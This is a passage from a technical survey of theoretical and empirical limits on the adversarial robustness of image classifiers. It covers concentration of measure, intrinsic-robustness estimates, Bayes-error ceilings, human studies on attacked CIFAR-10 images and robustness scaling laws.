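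The second term comes from a tradeoff that applies to every classifier. Suppose the more likely label changes and then changes back within a short interval of width h. If a classifier keeps the same label throughout, it makes extra errors of order h^(β+1), because the label probability differs from 1/2 by about h^β over a width of h. Switching labels instead leaves all inputs within ε of a switch open to attack, which adds error of order ε. Keeping the same label therefore produces less error when h is below about ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.1, or ten times ε.

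The method that achieves the rate divides the cube into cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each, and predicts one label where the polynomial is above 1/2 and the other where it is below. The cells are at least about ε^(1/(β+1)) wide, so the classifier smooths out changes that would add too much adversarial error if it followed them.

Regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, needs less smoothing. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found that the best guaranteed squared error under attack is of order

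n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + ε^(2·min(β, 1)).

Here cells about as wide as the budget are enough, because a small shift changes a smooth prediction only slightly, whereas it can flip a label. For β ≤ 1, the attack begins to dominate once ε exceeds about n^(−1/(2β+d)). The shape of the region the adversary can reach hardly matters, as long as the region extends far enough in at least one direction.

Peng and Yang also show why ordinary accuracy does not guarantee robustness. A prediction rule on the interval from 0 to 1 can be accurate everywhere except on a fine grid of isolated points. A random input almost never lands on the grid, so the average error is tiny. But an adversary can move any input to a grid point with a very small change, so the error under attack stays large. A lookup table that answers correctly only at its stored examples has a similar weakness.

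For classification, the two goals can also conflict when data is limited. Zhang and colleagues consider a learner that must reach the best possible rate without an attack. With one feature, β = 1, α = 1/2 and an attack budget of n^(−1/2), this learner can guarantee an excess robust risk of order n^(−1/3). A learner allowed to give up some ordinary accuracy can guarantee n^(−3/8). Both rates go to zero as n grows, and with a million examples they differ by a factor of less than 2, ignoring constants.

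### Where the rates are useful

The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the sampling part of each bound. The classification column uses β = α = 1.

| Dimensions | Bound of Kim and Kwon | Minimax rate for classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁵ |
| 3,072 | about 10⁹²⁵ | about 10⁴⁶³ |

These requirements are ordinary when there are only a few features. In two dimensions with 10,000 examples, the sampling term is about 0.01 if we ignore the constant, so if the budget is well above 0.01, it matters more than further data. In ten dimensions, the sampling term is about 0.2, and the theory is already of limited use unless the data are very plentiful or the label probabilities are very smooth.

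Zhang and colleagues' experiments use data with at most three dimensions. One experiment classifies 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant using three measurements, rescaled from 0 to 1. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.08, their method had a test error of 6.4% under attack, compared with 6.8% for a neural network trained with PGD and 7.0% for one trained with TRADES. Two nearest-neighbour methods had errors of 8.9% and 9.6%.

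For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the guaranteed rates barely improve with any dataset people could collect. Robust learning from images may still be possible, because the lower bounds concern the hardest distribution in a very broad family, and photographs do not fill the unit cube as the theorems assume. The adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues classified most unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which smoothness alone could not have guaranteed. Photographs must therefore have additional structure that networks can learn from, and a useful population bound for images would have to account for it.

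## Concentration of measure and the robustness of image distributions

The lower bounds discussed so far depend on examples of different classes lying close together. Another kind starts from a classifier's ordinary errors. In many high-dimensional spaces, most of the space lies within a short distance of any set of moderate probability, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier errs on such a set, an adversary can move most inputs into it with small changes. In 2018 several groups proved that this makes adversarial examples unavoidable for certain distributions, and researchers have since tried to measure whether the same is true of photographs.

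### The Gaussian case

Let c(x) be the true label of x, and let E be the error region of a classifier f, the set of inputs where f(x) differs from c(x). The probability α of E is the ordinary error rate. Let E_ε be the set of inputs within ε of E. The adversary can reach an error from exactly these inputs, so the adversarial risk is the probability of E_ε.

Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget. If f errs whenever the first coordinate is below some number t, then α = Φ(t), so t = Φ⁻¹(α). An input is within ε of an error if its first coordinate is below t + ε. The adversarial risk is therefore

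Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

This error region is a half-space, and half-spaces gain the least probability when they expand, as in the earlier proof for Gaussian classes of unequal size. The formula is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier with error rate α.

With α = 5% and ε = 1, the formula gives Φ(−1.645 + 1) ≈ 0.26, so at least 26% of inputs lie within distance 1 of an error. The fraction is higher for other error regions of the same probability. For example, it is 34% if the classifier errs on both tails of the first coordinate, with 2.5% of the inputs in each.

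| Budget ε | Error rate 5% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 4% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 24% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but a typical input has length √n. With 784 features that length is 28, so a perturbation of size 4 is only a seventh of it. When the classifier is 99% accurate, 95% of inputs are within that distance of an error.

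### What counts as an error

This adversarial risk uses the alternative definition from the first section, which compares f(x′) with the true label of x′ instead of the label of x. The two definitions agree when no allowed change alters the true label, which is plausible for small changes to photographs.

Concentration limits the robustness only of classifiers whose error rate is at least some chosen α. A classifier without errors has an empty error region, so the bound is zero at every budget. Concentration therefore gives no lower bound on the optimal robust risk R*(ε). The transport bounds for threes and sevens, by contrast, hold even for classifiers with no ordinary errors.

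*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) also discusses a third definition, under which the adversary succeeds by changing the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was right, so even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable. If a classifier divides a standard Gaussian into two equally likely labels, at least 68% of inputs lie within distance 1 of an input that gets the other label, even if every answer is correct.

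### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect on an artificial 500-dimensional problem. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart, then tested it on 20 million new points and found no errors. But an attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack was a form of PGD that returned to the sphere after every step, so the adversarial examples it found were possible inputs with the same true label as the starting points.

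Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, one coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. The error region that is hardest to reach is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the greatest possible average distance is about

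Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

In 500 dimensions, the distance allowed is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one error in ten million. To double the distance from 0.10, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

The researchers trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets of different sizes. In every network whose error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for an error region the size of that network's.

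A robust classifier nevertheless exists. One of the architectures squares its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid, so it is possible to check exactly whether the boundary lies between the spheres. With unlimited training data it did, so an adversary could find no errors. With one million examples, the ellipsoid crossed a sphere along 325 of its 500 axes, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the problem almost perfectly with a modest amount of data. It links points that lie within a certain distance of each other. Points on the inner sphere then form one tightly connected group, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated, and a small perturbation does not change this pattern.

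The spheres are 0.3 apart, so with fixed labels the optimal robust risk is 0 for every budget below 0.15. But if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, at least 46% of that sphere lies within reach of an error at a budget of 0.1. The vulnerability on this problem therefore comes from the classifier's small error rate rather than from the classes themselves.

### The general theorem and its rivals

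Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody showed that the argument works in any concentrated space. Let κ(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. If a classifier's error rate is greater than κ(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs lie farther than b from every error, and call this set S. Every error is then farther than b from S. By the definition of κ, at most a share κ(b) of the inputs can be that far from S, which contradicts the assumption about the error rate. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error. The definition then applies to this larger set, so increasing the budget by b₂ leaves at most a share κ(b₂) of the inputs out of reach.

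In many standard spaces, κ(b) falls roughly like exp(−b²n) when typical distances are scaled to about 1, so a budget of order 1/√n is enough. These spaces include spheres, cubes, suitably scaled Gaussians, and any data with n independent features when the budget limits how many features the adversary may change. With 10,000 such features and an error rate of 1%, changing 304 features, or about 3%, is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an adversary can find such changes in polynomial time when the features are independent. The 3% figure does not carry over to images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

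Other theorems make different assumptions about the data. Ali Shafahi and colleagues assume that the density of the inputs is nowhere much larger than a uniform density. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi assume that a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into the inputs. Elvis Dohmatob (2019) assumes that each class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality, as Gaussian classes do. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most such theorems came without experiments showing that real datasets meet their assumptions.

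Photographs may well not meet the assumptions of the impossibility theorems. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) discusses localized distributions, which concentrate most of their mass in a small part of the input space instead of spreading it smoothly, and to which the theorems do not apply. A robust classifier can exist only if the distribution is localized, but localization does not guarantee one, because the classes may still lie too close together. Localization and a condition that keeps the classes apart are together sufficient, but checking that condition for real photographs is generally intractable.

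Concentration can apply to a network's weights instead of its inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a concentration result for rotations to prove that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth. Since training changes the weights, we can infer little from this result about the best achievable robustness.

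### Searching for sets that expand little

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to measure concentration from a sample of images. They look for a set E that contains at least a share α of the images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. A classifier could be wrong on E and right everywhere else, so the smallest possible share of images within ε of such a set is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier with an error rate of at least α. The corresponding highest robust accuracy is called intrinsic robustness.

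A search may miss the best set, so its result is an upper bound on this lowest risk. If the search finds a set that expands very little, concentration does not force a high risk on classifiers with that error rate. But this does not prove that anyone can learn a robust classifier, because building the imaginary classifier requires the true label of every input outside E. If the search finds only sets that expand a lot, the result is inconclusive, because a set that expands less may exist.

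The search also has to avoid a problem similar to the lookup table in the previous section. A set of isolated points, consisting of 1% of the sample images, would hardly expand when measured on the sample, but new images would almost never fall in it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed only simple shapes. They used a union of balls for an ℓ2 adversary and everything outside a number of boxes for an ℓ∞ adversary. They proved that the best value for these shapes approaches the true value as the number of shapes grows, provided that the sample grows fast enough.

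To place the boxes, their program clusters the most densely packed images and draws a box around each cluster. The error region is everything outside the boxes, which keeps the dense clusters out of the adversary's reach as far as possible. The search still overfit somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the error region expanded by a budget of 8/255 covered 13.7% of the images used in the search but 18.1% of the test images.

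### Half-spaces

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with a single half-space. A half-space remains a half-space when it expands, and the distance to it has a simple formula, so the program can count the vulnerable images exactly. The program tries the directions along which the images vary most, adjusts each direction to suit the adversary's norm, and places the cut so that a share α of the images lies beyond it.

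They first tested both methods on samples from a standard Gaussian with 784 features, for which the true minimum is known. For α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, it is 26.0%. The half-space method gave 26.4% and the boxes gave 89.8%, so the boxes greatly overstated the concentration of the Gaussian. The image results suggest that the boxes also overstated the concentration of the image distributions. The table shows the share of test images within the adversary's reach under each method.

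| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Share in the error region | Within reach, boxes | Within reach, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | about 1.2% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5–6% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5–6% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Half-spaces do well because images vary much more in some directions than in others. For a Gaussian with unequal variances and an ℓ2 adversary, Prescott and colleagues show that ε/s replaces ε in the formula, where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. If s = 10, the bound for α = 5% and ε = 1 falls from 26% to about 6%.

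Gilmer and colleagues had already noticed this on MNIST. A half-space along the direction of greatest variation contained 1% of the images and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from an image. A half-space along a direction with little variation contained only 0.01% of the images but lay at an average distance of 0.084. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of about 1.3, much closer to the images than its error rate required.

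### Comparison with trained networks

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the error rates of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, choosing error regions about as large as the networks' ordinary error. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, the network misclassified 10.7% of attacked images. The estimate using boxes was 8.3%, which suggested that the network was already close to the limit, but the half-space estimate of 1.8% shows that concentration leaves much more room for improvement.

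A later network has also achieved a lower robust error than the 2019 estimate from the boxes, so that estimate was not a true lower limit on risk. The certified MNIST network of Melis and colleagues has an ordinary error of 1.15% and a robust error of at most 6.02% at the same budget, while the boxes gave 7.2% for an error region of that size. This comparison assumes that changes within the budget do not turn one digit into another.

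On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network of Madry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% of attacked ones, while the boxes gave 29% for a similar ordinary error. The best networks on RobustBench now misclassify about 26% of attacked images. The half-space grows from 5.2% to only 6.3%, so concentration alone forces at most about one percentage point of extra risk at that error rate. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason networks are vulnerable on these datasets. Similarly, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

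### A ceiling from generative models

The set searches cannot prove that robustness is limited, because a better set may always exist. Zhang, Chen and colleagues derived a bound in the other direction, for images from a generative model. Such a model has a function g_i for each class i that turns a vector of Gaussian noise into an image. Suppose that moving the noise vector by a short distance s moves the image by at most L·s. An adversary who may change the image by ε can then reach every image whose noise vector lies within ε/L. Applying the Gaussian bound to the noise gives

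adversarial risk ≥ Σ p_i Φ(Φ⁻¹(α_i) + ε/L) − δ,

where p_i is the share of class i, α_i is the classifier's error rate on that class, and δ is the probability that the condition on L fails.

To raise the risk from 5% to 26%, ε would have to equal L. The estimated values of L were far larger than the usual budgets, at roughly 8 to 10 for most digits and 10 to 15 for most classes of photographs. These estimates used a separate generator for each class. A single generator for all the digits had a much larger L of 27, and the earlier theorem of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi then gave no information at any ℓ2 budget below 3.

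The experiments used generated MNIST digits and generated photographs from ten ImageNet classes, chosen to match the classes in CIFAR-10. The photographs were reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images, but the experiments did not include CIFAR-10 itself. The ceilings in the table assume an error rate of 1.5% on each digit and 15% on each class of photographs, close to the lowest error rates of the trained networks.

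| Generated images and ℓ2 budget | Ceiling on robust accuracy | Best trained network under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits, 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Photographs, 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Photographs, 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

These ceilings are estimates because nobody can compute L exactly for a large generator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimated L as the largest value among random nearby noise vectors, which is usually too low. The proven ceiling would therefore be higher, and the gap between it and the networks' robustness would be wider. It would still apply only to generated images, which may differ from real ones.

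To see whether the ceilings were far too high, the researchers also ran an attack that could use only images the generator can produce. The networks resisted this attack much better than the unrestricted one, and their accuracy came closer to the ceiling, especially on photographs. A hypothetical classifier that makes the same errors as a network on images the generator can produce, and is right on all other inputs, would have robust accuracy equal to the network's accuracy under the restricted attack. If that attack found most of the errors it could reach, the best possible robustness lies between that accuracy and the ceiling, well above what the networks achieved against the unrestricted attack.

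### Errors on ambiguous images

A classifier may be unlikely to make its errors in a set that expands little. Zhang and Evans (2021) show this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two Gaussian clusters labelled by the line midway between them. For a small α, the half-space that expands least lies at the far end of one cluster, where even a simple classifier would get every label right. Real classifiers make most of their errors near the boundary.

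They therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, which records how a group of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 60% of people call an image a cat, 30% call it a dog and the official label is "cat", the image's uncertainty score is 0.7. The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans searched for error regions with an average score of at least 0.17.

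For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an error rate of about 8%, this requirement lowered the estimated intrinsic robustness from 90% to 82%. The best trained network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, so the requirement accounted for about a third of the gap between 90% and 66%. The estimate depends strongly on the error rate and was 91% when that rate was about 5%. MNIST has no matching figure because the method needs labels from several people for each image.

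Zhang and Evans present 82% as the most one can hope for at that error rate, but they found this figure by heuristic search. A better set with the same average uncertainty would raise it, so a network could exceed 82% robust accuracy without contradicting any theorem. The threshold of 0.17 is based on the errors of existing networks, and a future network may make its errors elsewhere.

They also tried letting a network decline to answer on the most ambiguous images. Skipping the 2% with scores above 0.7 raised one network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the network had erred under attack on every image it skipped, its robust accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%. Most of its errors under attack were therefore on images that people found much less ambiguous.

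## Ambiguous images, human errors and the ceiling on CIFAR-10

People disagree about what some photographs show. These ambiguous images limit accuracy even without an adversary, and an adversary can make more images ambiguous. Several researchers have estimated how far this lowers the best possible robust accuracy (one minus the robust risk) on CIFAR-10. Their estimates don't come from an exact optimum for a fixed set of images, so it is less clear what each one bounds.

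### Blurring the data

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that a classifier trained to give the same answer everywhere within ε of an image in effect fits a blurred version of the data. In this version, each image moves to a random point within ε of its original position and keeps its label.

Blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. The best classifier picks the class with the most weight at each point, so its accuracy is the total of these largest weights. Blurring replaces each class's weight at a point with its average over the surrounding ball. The largest of these averages is never more than the average of the largest weights over the ball, so the best classifier's accuracy cannot increase.

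The Bayes error of the blurred data is a lower bound on the optimal robust risk, because an adversary could move every image at random without looking at the classifier. But this is a weak attack, since a random move rarely points towards another class.

Zhang and Sun therefore add a second step. They take the best classifier for the blurred data and count every blurred input within ε of the classifier's decision boundary as an error, because the classifier's answer changes within that distance. For inputs farther from the boundary, they count only ordinary errors. They call the total the irreducible robustness error and treat one minus this total as an upper bound on certified accuracy.

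This second step counts too much. The inputs have already moved by up to ε during blurring, and the second step lets them move by up to ε again. Consider two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line, with means −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.5:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Bayes error | 0.159 |
| Bayes error after blurring | 0.168 |
| Optimal robust risk | 0.309 |
| Zhang and Sun's irreducible error | 0.316 |

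A classifier that switches its answer at 0 has a robust risk of 0.309, so 0.316 cannot be a lower bound. The formula's error can be much larger. For two very tight clusters at −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.9, the same classifier has a robust risk of 0, but the formula gives 0.39.

If the class densities are positive everywhere, the formula is an upper bound on the optimal robust risk. In that case, it equals the robust risk of a particular classifier on blurred inputs. Averaging that classifier's outputs over the blur gives a soft classifier for the original inputs whose robust risk is no higher. Some classifier can therefore reach an accuracy of one minus the formula, so this value is not a ceiling.

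The two steps together still give useful bounds on the optimal robust risk. Zhang and Sun tested Moons, an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes of known density. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the Bayes error after blurring is 9.24% and the full formula gives 14.28%, so the optimal robust risk lies between these values. Their certified network had an error of 15.76%. They concluded that it could improve by at most 1.5 percentage points, but the lower bound of 9.24% leaves room for up to 6.5.

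They also propose a stricter bound, which requires the classifier to match the true label of every input near an image. If any nearby input has an uncertain label, the image counts as an error. In Moons every point can belong to either class, so every classifier has zero robust accuracy by this standard. People disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images, and the stricter bound would count all of these as errors, however few people dissented.

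### The estimate for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper bound of 67.49%. They compare it with the best certified accuracy, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Melis and colleagues' certified network has since reached 65.1%, still below the supposed ceiling.

To apply the formula to photographs, Zhang and Sun had to estimate the density of each class. They used kernel density estimation, which puts a cloud of probability around each image and adds the clouds together. The estimated error depends largely on the width of the clouds. It is close to 0 when they are very narrow, because the classes hardly overlap, and approaches 90% when they are so wide that all ten classes merge. Zhang and Sun report neither the width they used nor a margin of error.

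The blurring is far too small to make the CIFAR-10 images overlap. A random ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 moves an image about 0.25 in ℓ2 distance, while the nearest image of another class is typically 8 to 11 away. Almost all the overlap must therefore come from the clouds, and nobody has shown that clouds of that width describe real photographs.

Attacks on trained networks also cast doubt on the 67.49% ceiling at 2/255. The leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a budget four times as large. If the ceiling were correct, AutoAttack would have to be missing damaging changes on about 6% of the test images, which is possible but unlikely given that it searched a much larger region around each one.

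A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), presents the same formula as the exact optimum, which the Gaussian example rules out. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the label probabilities may be hard to obtain. Their paper is mainly about a weaker requirement that lets a classifier change its answer on a small share κ of the ball around an image. With κ = 10%, a network reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

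This weaker requirement gives little protection against an adversary who searches for the worst point. Zhang and Sun prove that the best classifier under it has a constant answer within an ℓ∞ distance of

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

of each input that meets the requirement, where n is the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 image and κ = 10%, that is about 0.05% of the original budget.

### How people classify attacked images

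Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that now leads RobustBench and compared it with people. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including 632 that it misclassifies without any attack.

Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these 2,629 images on a web page. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

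On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If we assume that both they and GPT-4 would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, the people's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46% and GPT-4's is 85.31%.

The human figure of 90.46% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. A classifier may be able to do better by using details that people miss. The figure may also overstate human robustness, because AutoAttack chose the changes to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might do more damage. People also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images without an attack, which accounts for roughly a third of their errors. The sample was also very small, with only three colleagues taking part.

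Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for attacked images that no longer showed the labelled object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, an attacked horse could look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

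An invalid image does not always increase the best classifier's error. Suppose an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog. The best classifier can still answer "horse" unless the adversary can produce the same picture from a photograph of a real dog. Dai and colleagues calculated that no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes conflict in this way at 8/255. But if people see a dog in the picture, similar photographs of real dogs may well exist outside the dataset. The population optimum at 8/255 would then be above zero, even though the sample optimum is exactly zero.

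### Changes that alter the true class

The larger budgets common on MNIST leave more room for such changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to turn one digit into another without exceeding the budget. Their program took a test digit, rotated and shifted training digits of other classes to find the closest match, and altered the test digit to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

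Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network tested on these images had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's images at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's answers only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, its answers matched people's only 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, and the network's answers count as right under the robust risk R_ε because the label stays fixed. But a person looking at the altered digit would usually call the answer wrong.

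These results also weaken the earlier MNIST comparison between concentration estimates and a certified network, which depends on the assumption that no change of up to 0.3 turns one digit into another. That assumption is false for at least a fifth of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

Adversarial training made the problem worse. On images that the program had altered within a budget of 0.3 and that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Its test accuracy did not reveal this, because MNIST digits are centred and upright, and the test set contains few images like the altered ones. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

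Tramèr and colleagues attribute the conflict to the norm. In one of their ImageNet examples, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A classifier that ignores every change of this size will miss the pineapple, but making it sensitive to all such changes may cause it to react to the noise. They also prove that designing a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

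In earlier work on CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at only 8/255, probably because their network was so robust. They cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people too.

### Predicting accuracy from model size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how much larger models and datasets would help. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

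loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, where 0 means no measured difference. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but the last term doesn't. The loss is the TRADES loss.

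They convert the loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

This is the accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Each adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because the attack needs ten steps.

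Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated. The formula predicts 73.7% accuracy under PGD for a network of this size, and the network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The prediction was therefore right to within about a point, although the dataset was five times larger than any used to fit the formula.

The table shows the formula's predictions for larger training runs, with compute divided efficiently between model size and data. The first row is the existing run, and its last column shows what perfect synthetic images would have added.

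| Training operations | Best image generator in the study | Perfect image generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹ | 74% | 78% |
| 1.4 × 10²² | 76% | 81% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Accuracy rises slowly because the scaling exponents are small. Halving the part of the loss that can still shrink takes more than 350 times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect synthetic images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

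Robustness also depends on how training compute is split between model size and data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous leader, which had 267 million parameters. The smaller network used the same training compute but more data.

### Why the plateau is not a bound

The scaling law describes one family of networks, WideResNets, trained by one method, whereas the lower bounds from matching images cover every classifier. The law's constant term includes every source of loss that did not shrink as the models and datasets grew. Ambiguous and invalid images may contribute to it, but so may the architecture, the training loss or the attack used in training. A better method could have a lower constant and pass 90%.

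The plateau also depends on which formula is fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second one with a different term for data quality, and its constant was 0.52 instead of 0.48. With that constant, the same conversion gives a plateau of 87%. Both plateau estimates assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds well beyond the observed accuracies.

The match between the predicted plateau and the human accuracy of 90.46% is weak support for a real limit near 90%, though it has been presented as evidence for one. The human accuracy was measured on images designed to fool a network with 74% accuracy, and an attack on a network near the plateau would produce different images. The two figures could also agree by chance, since using another reasonable curve moves the plateau by three points.

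### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard since 2024

RobustBench still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024.

The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, modifies the same network after training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification reduces it to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. RobustBench accepts such adapted attacks from other researchers and lists the lowest accuracy found alongside the AutoAttack result.

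The lack of progress since 2024 fits the forecast of slow gains but tests it only weakly. The formula predicts that ten times as much compute would add only about 2.4 points, and none of the later leaderboard results come from a training run of that size. Testing the plateau itself would require accuracies much closer to 90%.

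## Why trained networks fall short of the bounds

Trained networks make far more errors under attack than the lower bounds require. The architecture may be too limited, training may stop at poor weights, or there may be too few training images. The network with the lowest cross-entropy loss may also not be the most robust one, and there may be no fast algorithm that finds a robust classifier. These causes need different remedies, so researchers have tried to separate them.

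### Splitting the gap

Fix an architecture, a training set and a budget, and compare five classifiers:

- f₀ has the lowest robust error rate of all classifiers on the population, so R_ε(f₀) = R*(ε).
- f₁ has the lowest robust error rate on the population among networks of the chosen architecture.
- f₂ is the network with the lowest robust cross-entropy on the population.
- f₃ is the network with the lowest robust cross-entropy on the training images.
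- f₄ is the network that training actually produces.

Writing R for R_ε, the gap is

R(f₄) − R*(ε) = [R(f₄) − R(f₃)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₁) − R(f₀)].

From left to right, the brackets measure the effects of imperfect optimisation, limited data, the surrogate loss and the architecture. Only the first two can be negative, because a network that has not reached the lowest training loss may do better than f₃ on new images.

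Computational hardness has no bracket of its own. It is a possible reason why no practical training method can make the sum small.

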